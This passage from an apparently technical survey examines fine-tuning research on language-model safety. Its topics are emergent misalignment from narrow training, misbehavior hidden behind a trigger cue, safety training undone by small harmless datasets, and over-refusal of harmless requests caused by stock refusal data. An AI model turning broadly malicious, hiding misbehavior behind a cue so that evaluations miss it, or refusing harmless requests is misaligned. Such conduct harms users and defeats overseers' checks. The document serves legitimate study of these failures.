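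A shortcut that works across the whole dataset might explain both results, while recall of individual examples explains neither. A general tendency to do harm makes insecure code more likely, so it lowers the training loss even if the model doesn't learn the narrower rule "write insecure code when asked for code". Such a tendency would be a shortcut, though a much more general one than reacting to an alarming word.

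### A trait the model already had

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argue that narrow training amplifies a persona the model learned in pretraining. They first showed that training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones.

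To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 to see which affected misalignment. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

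Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

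Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without removing a model's safety training, although that loss may contribute in ordinary models. The OpenAI team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

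Misaligned models also recover quickly. GPT-4o's misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. This resembles the fast recovery of old abilities after short fine-tuning runs. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that such recoveries can depend on superficial features of the data. In its experiments, realignment looked almost immediate until the researchers removed a difference in response length. Models could then go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

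### Why not learn the narrow rule?

A persona explains how a model could misbehave broadly, but not why training produces the persona instead of the narrow rule. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrow rule is harder to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the general solution scored better on measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and was also less misaligned elsewhere. On the larger sets of test questions, the biggest difference in misalignment within such a pair was about 4 points out of 100, so they found no clearly narrower solution. In most cases, a lower training loss came with more misalignment.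 This is weak evidence that a narrow solution is hard to find, because they tried only a few of the ways to train a model by changing the schedule.

Reinforcement learning offers another kind of evidence. The OpenAI team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned in many of the settings they tried. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted a persona of its own, such as a "bad boy". Each reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written target answer, so the training probably brought out a trait that was already in the model.

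### Tokens that every prompt shares

Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2026, the Piggyback Hypothesis. On this view, the new behavior becomes linked to tokens that occur in every input, such as those of the chat template. The template is the fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends. Fine-tuning would then affect answers to unrelated questions because those inputs contain the same tokens.

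If the effect depends on the prompt template used in training, switching to a different template afterward should reduce it. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this for a milder problem, the loss of safety after training on harmless mathematics exercises. Switching templates often made the model safer while preserving some of its gain in mathematics. However, the improvement was clearest when the new template contained a safety instruction, which may have helped on its own.

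A template can't be the whole explanation, because answers vary widely even when the template stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) appended one or a few random tokens to questions and had a language model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Ratings for the same question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the activation at a template token also depends on the text before it.

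The common element might instead be in the answers. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, examined a model trained on bad medical advice and scored each answer token by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. In the Llama model, words of unwarranted certainty such as "completely" and "perfectly" had high scores more often than expected, and medical terms less often. The researchers then trained new models on the same text, but removed 40% of the answer tokens from the loss:

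| Tokens removed from the loss | Misaligned answers, Llama 1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

So a tone shared by all the answers may matter more than their subject. But the highest-scoring tokens were also the hardest for the original model to predict, so removing them took away more of the training signal than removing random tokens did. The model also became much worse at predicting new examples of the bad advice, so part of its good behavior may come from having learned less. In Qwen, the preference for words of certainty largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how rare the words were.

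### Spillover from a few examples

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, changing a model's output on a few inputs must also change its output on others. Their theory doesn't rely on personas or templates.

The argument is simplest for a model with a single output that is linear in its weights. Let $J_x$ be the row of derivatives of the output on input $x$ with respect to the weights. Changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes that output by $J_x\Delta$. To change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples by a vector $r$, $\Delta$ must satisfy $J_S\Delta = r$, where $J_S$ stacks the rows for all the examples. Gradient descent finds the shortest such $\Delta$, which is a combination of these rows. This $\Delta$ has length at least $\lVert r\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J_S$.

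Now consider other inputs. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest average squared effect on them of a unit step in any direction that combines the training rows. The average squared change in their outputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(J_x\Delta)^2\big] \;\ge\; \gamma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, spillover is unavoidable, however little the weights move. The full theorem covers nonlinear models trained with squared loss, provided their weights stay close to where they started.

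Suppose a two-weight linear model has to raise its output on the input (1, 0) by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is (1, 0). It also raises the output on (3, 4) by 3 and leaves the output on (0, 5) unchanged, so the output on a distant input can change more than the output on the training input.

In experiments with a linear model and a small attention network, spillover increased as the training and test inputs overlapped more. Penalizing movement away from the original weights made the updates smaller, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

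This theory concerns small datasets. Each new example adds directions over which $\gamma$ takes its minimum, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows. The theory therefore explains how a few bird names could affect other answers better than it explains how thousands of code examples could. Awasthi and colleagues did not test it on large language models. It guarantees only that outputs change, and doesn't predict that they will turn Victorian or malicious.

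### Reach and abstraction

Reach is the range of inputs on which fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, and abstraction is how general the changed feature is. The constant shift that makes baking words more likely in unrelated text has wide reach but little abstraction. A disposition to do harm is more abstract because it can appear as a lie, a dangerous tip or a plan for a robbery, depending on the question.

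We can't tell how abstract a change is just from finding that fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between risky and safe options, without telling it which was which. The model could then describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. They used LoRA on a single layer, and the vectors it added lay almost exactly along one line, both on the training prompts and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training only one added vector produced the same self-descriptions. The top tokens for one safety vector included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages.

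A constant vector can therefore encode an abstract concept if the model already represents that concept and uses it in many tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where trained steering vectors achieved most of the improvement of full fine-tuning.

The vector doesn't determine how broadly behavior changes either. In another task, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Although they added the vector to every prompt, the model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Apparently the vector changed the last token's attention query in a way that led to risky choices only when the trigger was present. But the model could not reliably report that it had such a trigger, so it had learned the conditional behavior without the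 broader self-knowledge.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can test how abstract that direction is. If steering a model that was not fine-tuned on the narrow dataset produces varied misbehavior suited to each question, the direction represents more than a set of words. The toxic persona feature has this effect, but it doesn't account for all of emergent misalignment. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which came from other features, such as one for sarcasm. The mixture of misbehavior also varied between training sets, and insecure code produced the most distinctive one.

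Li, Dai and colleagues gave misaligned models 822 real user prompts. For each prompt, they calculated how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the training data. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, and the correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't push the model equally hard on every input. However, the correlations use the best layer in each case and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, both of which make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

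In the spillover experiments, by contrast, more distant inputs sometimes changed more. The two results are compatible because Li, Dai and colleagues measured only the angle between activations, not their length, and the distant inputs in the spillover experiments were larger. In the two-weight example, (3, 4) changes more than (1, 0) because it is longer, even though it points in a somewhat different direction.

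Li, Dai and colleagues also dispute the idea of one general evil persona:

- Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.
- In the model Olmo, removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.
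- Models that were merely told to be evil showed almost no relationship with distance on average.

The last comparison is less convincing than its average suggests, because the correlation for models told to be evil ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for Olmo it was about the same as after fine-tuning. The results on format and direction are stronger and fit the OpenAI team's finding that insecure code activates a different mixture of features. Narrow training seems to amplify several existing traits, in proportions that depend on the data.

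### Broad misbehavior behind a narrow cue

Dubiński and colleagues separated reach from abstraction more directly. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. They then asked general questions, once in the usual way and once with an instruction to put the answer in a code template like those in the training data:

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, usual prompt | Misaligned, code template |
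|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When ordinary conversation made up a tenth of the training data, the models looked almost normal. But when the template appeared, they misbehaved in ways far more serious than writing insecure code. The added conversation limited where the change showed up, but didn't make it less abstract. The same effect may explain why adding a little unrelated text can weaken the constant trace in a model's activations.

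Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations, rather than on a mix of the two, also misbehaved when given cues related to code. GPT-4.1 became misaligned even after training on the educational control, which had first seemed not to cause misalignment, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

These results also change how to read the OpenAI team's experiments, which varied the share of incorrect answers while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Ordinary test questions may have missed a change that began well below the measured thresholds.

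### When clean data strengthens a hidden behavior

In those mixtures, ordinary data at least confined the misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it did the reverse, and a model learned a hidden behavior only after they added harmless examples. All the unwanted examples contained a cue, such as the user name Michael, and the clean ones were similar but lacked it. The table shows how often models displayed the behavior when the cue was present:

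| Unwanted examples | Behavior tested | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the stated criteria of small tasks | Broad misalignment | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labeled 7 | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

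The first three rows come from Qwen3-8B and the last from a small image classifier. Without the cue, the behaviors stayed rare or near their original level. Training for the same number of steps on the unwanted examples alone still produced no German answers, so more training doesn't explain the German result. Variety in general doesn't explain it either, because the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions.

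Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which the task is a large feature and the cue a small one. Suppose the unwanted example is the input (3, 1) with target 1, where the first number represents the task and the second the cue. The smallest weights that fit it are (0.3, 0.1), so a conversation that contains the cue but not the task, (0, 1), yields only 0.1. Adding a clean example, (3, 0) with target 0, forces the weights to (0, 1), and the same conversation now yields 1. The clean example moves the credit to the cue because the cue distinguishes the two kinds of example, whereas the contrasting example in the earlier two-weight model moved the credit to the intended rule.

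Adding variety therefore does not always protect the model, and its effect depends on how the new examples differ from the old ones. The evidence comes from two small language models, trained almost entirely with LoRA, and most experiments used the same name as the cue. The regression also does not explain why Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had been trained on enough of the unwanted examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal each training example's source before mixing the data, but they have not tested whether this prevents the effect.

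## What does training on stock refusals change inside a model?

Real safety datasets resemble the example of 200 requests that all receive the same apology. Their harmful requests vary widely, but many of the answers reuse a few phrases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that this repetition distorts a model's activations and causes false refusals. Their datasets have about 100,000 examples each, so their evidence is about repetitive data rather than small datasets.

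### How repetitive are the answers?

Liu and colleagues compared the answers in three safety datasets with answers from general instruction data. One measure is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the total number of two-token sequences. If each word is a token, "I can't help I can't help" contains five pairs, three of them different, so it scores 0.6. Another measure is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$. Entropy is higher when the text is spread over more different tokens.

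| Source of the answers | Entropy | Distinct two-token sequences | Distinct tokens per 50-token segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 | 0.672 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 0.103 | 0.659 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 | 0.637 |
| Tülu 3, general part | 12.05 | 0.205 | 0.753 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.048 against 0.205, uses the least varied of the three safety datasets, which average 0.101. This measure also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common pairs recur. The last column avoids this by using segments of equal length, and the gap there is smaller. Some of the general data's variety comes from mixing languages, since its most frequent three-token sequences include Spanish phrases such as "sin embargo".

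"I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times in the safety part of Tülu 3. If that count covers all of the roughly 100,000 answers, at most about one in twenty contains the phrase. The safety answers are more repetitive than general ones, but far from identical.

### Principal components of the residual stream

To see what such data does inside a model, Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Their version, FlowLens, works as follows:

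1. Run many prompts through the model and save the residual stream at each prompt's last token after every layer.
2. Stack these vectors in one matrix, with a row for each prompt and layer, and subtract the average row.
3. Find the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.

They estimated that the vectors occupy about three dimensions and focused on the third direction, $v_3$. To compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model, they computed

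$$\text{score} = \left|\langle v_3^{\text{model}},\, v_3^{\text{reference}}\rangle\right|$$

which is 1 when the two directions lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B several times on Tülu 3 data, each time replacing more of the general examples with safety examples. They measured false refusals on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with harmful requests for comparison.

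| Share of safety data | Score | Reported false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that safety data causes false refusals by concentrating variation along a few directions. Across the eleven shares of safety data they tested, the score and the refusal rate have a correlation of about −0.94. But both change with the share of safety data, so any other quantity that changed steadily with it would also correlate strongly with refusals.

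The score measures how far one direction has turned, so it doesn't measure concentration either. The third direction can turn easily if the fourth accounts for nearly as much variation. The experiment also changes both the requests and the answers, so it can't isolate the effect of repetitive wording.

### Why 63% with no safety data?

The starting refusal rate is hard to explain, because a model with no safety examples in its fine-tuning data should rarely refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that three base models without safety fine-tuning refused 0.4%, 6.0% and 17.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

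Liu and colleagues define the reported figure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which isn't a standard measure of false refusal. In a later table, they use the heading "False Refusal" for scores where higher is better. The 63% may be overall accuracy. XSTest has 450 prompts, 250 of them harmless, so a model that answered everything would be right 56% of the time. The rise from 63% to 97% would then be an improvement, though 97% accuracy would be surprising for a model trained only on safety data.

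### A penalty that rewards concentration

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, the variance concentration loss. During fine-tuning, they collect residual-stream vectors from a window of middle layers, subtract the average and compute the singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each principal direction. They add this term to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight:

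$$\text{added term} = -\,\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

The fraction is the share of variation along the top $k$ of $d$ directions. If $k = 1$ and the squared singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the term is −0.6. If they change to 9, 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to −0.9. Because training lowers the loss, the term favors concentrating variation in the top $k$ directions.

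The abstract describes a term that "penalizes excessive variance concentration", but in the formula and the description of the method, the term rewards concentration. If the formula is right, the remedy increases the variance concentration that the paper identifies as a cause of false refusals.

The reported results are good either way. Higher is better on every test here:

| Test | 1B, ordinary SFT | 1B, added loss | 8B, ordinary SFT | 8B, added loss |
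|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal (XSTest) | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| False refusal (OKTest) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The added loss improved both kinds of safety score with almost no change in general ability. Four competing methods did worse on XSTest, and two of them did much worse than ordinary SFT on another false-refusal benchmark. But confirming the explanation would require a comparison in which the added loss has the opposite sign. Both models are also small, and the main analysis uses the smaller one.

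### Same requests, different answers

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide a cleaner test of stock phrases. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests stayed the same throughout, but the researchers rewrote the answers, which originally combined a refusal sentence with reasons. The table shows how often the models answered harmless XSTest requests and harmful requests from a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct:

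| Safety answers in training | Harmless answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

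For example, the Llama model trained on stock refusal sentences and reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained only on reasons gave instructions for the balloon but still declined to help blow up a house. Both models were trained on the same number of examples, so the difference comes from the answers. However, removing the stock sentences slightly increased compliance with harmful requests on this benchmark.

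Lack of variety doesn't explain every result. The answers containing only a refusal sentence were the most uniform, yet they caused fewer false refusals than the same sentences followed by reasons. The sentence's position also matters, since moving it to the end helped both models. A model that gives reasons first may have to use more of the request's content before it declines.

A model can also learn shortcuts from the requests themselves. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests while keeping the harmless parts. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it and retrieving documents legally. A Llama 3 variant that others had modified to refuse less initially declined 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After fine-tuning on only harmful requests and refusals,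 it declined all of them.

When the training data also included general examples, the model declined 71% of the cleaned requests and 45% of looser paraphrases. So it had learned to refuse partly because of harmless wording, and it refused less often as the wording grew less like the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that refusal spreads to harmless requests early in safety training, and attributes this to similarity between requests.

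Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned requests to write 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset. The model declined 96% of school mathematics problems after safety training with the general examples, but only 1% after safety training with the 248 examples. However, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark. The 248 examples provide the kind of contrast that helped the two-weight model, and this contrast mattered far more than the amount of data.

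### Varying the first word of a refusal

Repetition in the answers can concentrate refusal inside a model, according to Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. For a refusal that begins with token $r$, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the last activation is

$$g_i = Wp_i - w_r$$

where $p_i$ contains the model's next-token probabilities, the columns of $W$ are the output vectors for all tokens, and $w_r$ is the output vector for $r$. If every refusal starts with "I", then every example contributes the same $-w_r$. Different openings push the activations in different directions.

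Labunets measured this with the stable rank of a matrix, $\lVert M\rVert_F^2/\lVert M\rVert_2^2$, which is the matrix's total squared size divided by its squared size along its strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 when all rows lie along one line. For the matrix of target first tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so four equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 4.

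Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry prompts with refusals, varying the number of different first tokens from 1 to 16. Labunets then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each version until it declined at least 60% of the prompts. When the refusals had more varied openings, the differences between activations on declined and ordinary prompts had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer refusals.

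The prompts and the number of examples didn't change, so this is direct evidence about uniform answers. It supports the part of Liu and colleagues' account that says repetition leads to concentration, but it doesn't test whether concentration causes false refusals.

### Small weight changes that separate unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues had already found concentrated changes after safety training in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They trained small transformers on artificial requests that combined a task with a concept. Whether a request was safe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They compared three methods of safety training and supported some of the findings with Llama models.

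Safety training changes an MLP weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, which adds $\Delta W a$ to the output for an input activation $a$. This term was close to zero for safe requests but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that $W$ itself hardly produced. The change therefore moved unsafe requests into their own cluster. One direction came to account for nearly 62% of the spread in that cluster, compared with 12% for safe requests.

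Jain and colleagues also scaled $\Delta W$ up and down. Larger values strengthened refusal of unsafe requests while preserving performance on safe ones. Disguised unsafe requests that got past the safety training had activations like those of safe requests, so $\Delta W$ barely affected them.

This looks more like recognition of harm than a habit of apologizing to everyone. But the artificial data taught the model to answer every unsafe request with the same single token, which may explain some of the concentration, given Labunets's results. The training data also contained safe requests with ordinary answers, which a set of 200 apologies would lack.

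### Refusal in the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the start of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its own with "I am unable".

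Such an opening was enough to make even the base versions of these models appear safe. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had presumably learned how to continue a refusal from ordinary text.

A model can exploit this because the probability of a complete answer is a product:

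$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, having begun, continues it with probability 0.9. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.63 to 0.0009. But the model would still continue the answer 90% of the time once it had begun.

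Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of aligned models and their base models at each token of harmful answers, and found that they differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. The shrinking derivative helps explain this. After an apology, a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so it has less to learn from the later tokens.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes a way to make safety training affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. The method adds 256 safety examples, half of which have answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When an answer already contained ten harmful tokens, this training reduced the rate of harmful completions from 51.5% to 2.9%. General helpfulness declined only slightly.

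*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, under its assumptions, for both supervised fine-tuning and a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers. To reduce shallow alignment, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses staged preference training, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between positions 20 and 100.

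*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. Its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to answer, which spreads the change across the written assessment. Shallow refusal is therefore a common but avoidable result of safety training.

### Three training methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method also changes how refusal works inside a model. They fine-tuned three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and with ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are the shares of harmless XSTest requests that each model declined and of harmful StrongREJECT requests that it answered:

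| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless declined | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answered | Gemma-2-9B, harmless declined | Gemma-2-9B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless declined | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 72.1% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.6% | 34.3% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 62.4% | 7.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
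| ORPO | 34.4% | 1.2% | 31.6% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 3.8% |

Reasoning reduced both kinds of error in all three models. The safety training caused most of the false refusals, since the base models had few. But the researchers detected false refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

Researchers subtracted the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones at every layer. In Llama and Qwen, this difference peaked in a limited range of layers after SFT and ORPO but rose gradually after SFT with reasoning. Its direction was also more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of those and SFT with reasoning.

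Activation patching showed that the components controlling refusal varied by model and training method. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one MLP layer strongly promoted refusal, while ORPO spread the effects over several MLP layers. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effects fairly evenly over the tested components, while training with reasoning made them uneven. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects after all three methods.

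There is no simple link between concentrated refusal and false refusal. After SFT, Gemma's refusal was evenly spread, yet its false-refusal rate was 36%. After training with reasoning, its refusal was uneven, but it made almost no false refusals. This weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation, although an effect spread over many components can still lie along one direction in the activations.

The comparison is limited because SFT and ORPO did not use exactly the same data. SFT used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired answers. The evaluation was also not fully repeatable, since running it again on one ORPO model changed the model's response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

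Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal behavior that doesn't depend on a few components, can be strengthened without damaging other abilities, and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. For instance, pushing the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal lowered false refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, but steering an individual attention head didn't work reliably in any model they tried.

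### Recognition of harm or a stock phrase?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent refusal separately from their judgment of whether a request is harmful. Steering models along a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing that judgment, while steering along a harmfulness direction led them to treat harmless instructions as harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding a refusal direction was enough to make a model decline to list the health benefits of yoga.

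*HARC* (2026) found in five model families that the two directions separate in some layers. Models differ in how refusal uses the judgment, though. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and concluded that refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in another, while the result for the fourth was unclear. One of the paper's steering results in Llama also failed to replicate under a stricter control.

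A model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations still contain information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this information becomes easier to read as the answer continues, at least at the special tokens that mark an assistant's turn.

Training on stock refusals seems to teach a model both a phrase and when to use it, drawing on an ability to recognize harm that comes largely from pretraining. The model does more than memorize the phrase, because it declines harmful requests it hasn't seen. But harmless wording from the training requests can also trigger the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

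Kim and Kim provide the best evidence that the stock phrase itself contributes to this mismatch, because they changed the answers while keeping the requests the same. Training may also improve recognition of harmful requests, and the separate cluster that Jain and colleagues found is compatible with that. To distinguish better recognition from a stronger link to refusal, one could measure a model's judgments of harm before and after training on the same requests with fixed, varied or reasons-only answers.

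## Does safety training on small curated sets last and reach new cases?

After a model's safety training, developers or their customers often fine-tune it again, on anything from emails to mathematics problems, and users then send it requests unlike any in the safety data. The effects of training on a small safety dataset can survive later fine-tuning but fail to extend to new kinds of request, or the reverse.

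### Harmless data that weakens refusal

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026), about 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers were enough. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusals.

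Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, mostly using LoRA and 1,600 examples per run. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting models.

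Training on Alpaca raised compliance by that much in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, although the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to explain how to rob a bank before this training. It began to list the steps after training on Alpaca, but still declined after the same amount of training on mathematics.

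The two less damaging datasets are also the narrower ones, so a lack of variety in the later data is not usually what makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. Alpaca may do more damage because it contains direct answers to every sort of request, which rewards a general tendency to comply. A model can fit mathematics problems without changing how it responds to other requests.

Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the original models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in every model. The change appeared at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. In models that had become more compliant, harmful requests moved toward the harmless side at that token,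 and the separation between the two groups fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the other models. Refusal therefore seems to weaken as older abilities do early in fine-tuning, when behavior changes before the representations do.

Fine-tuning on very little data can undo a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Random examples weakened refusal about as much as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety. Training on a few safety examples then restored refusal.

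Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers, where a model turns its reading of a request into an answer. Part of their evidence is the empirical Fisher matrix,

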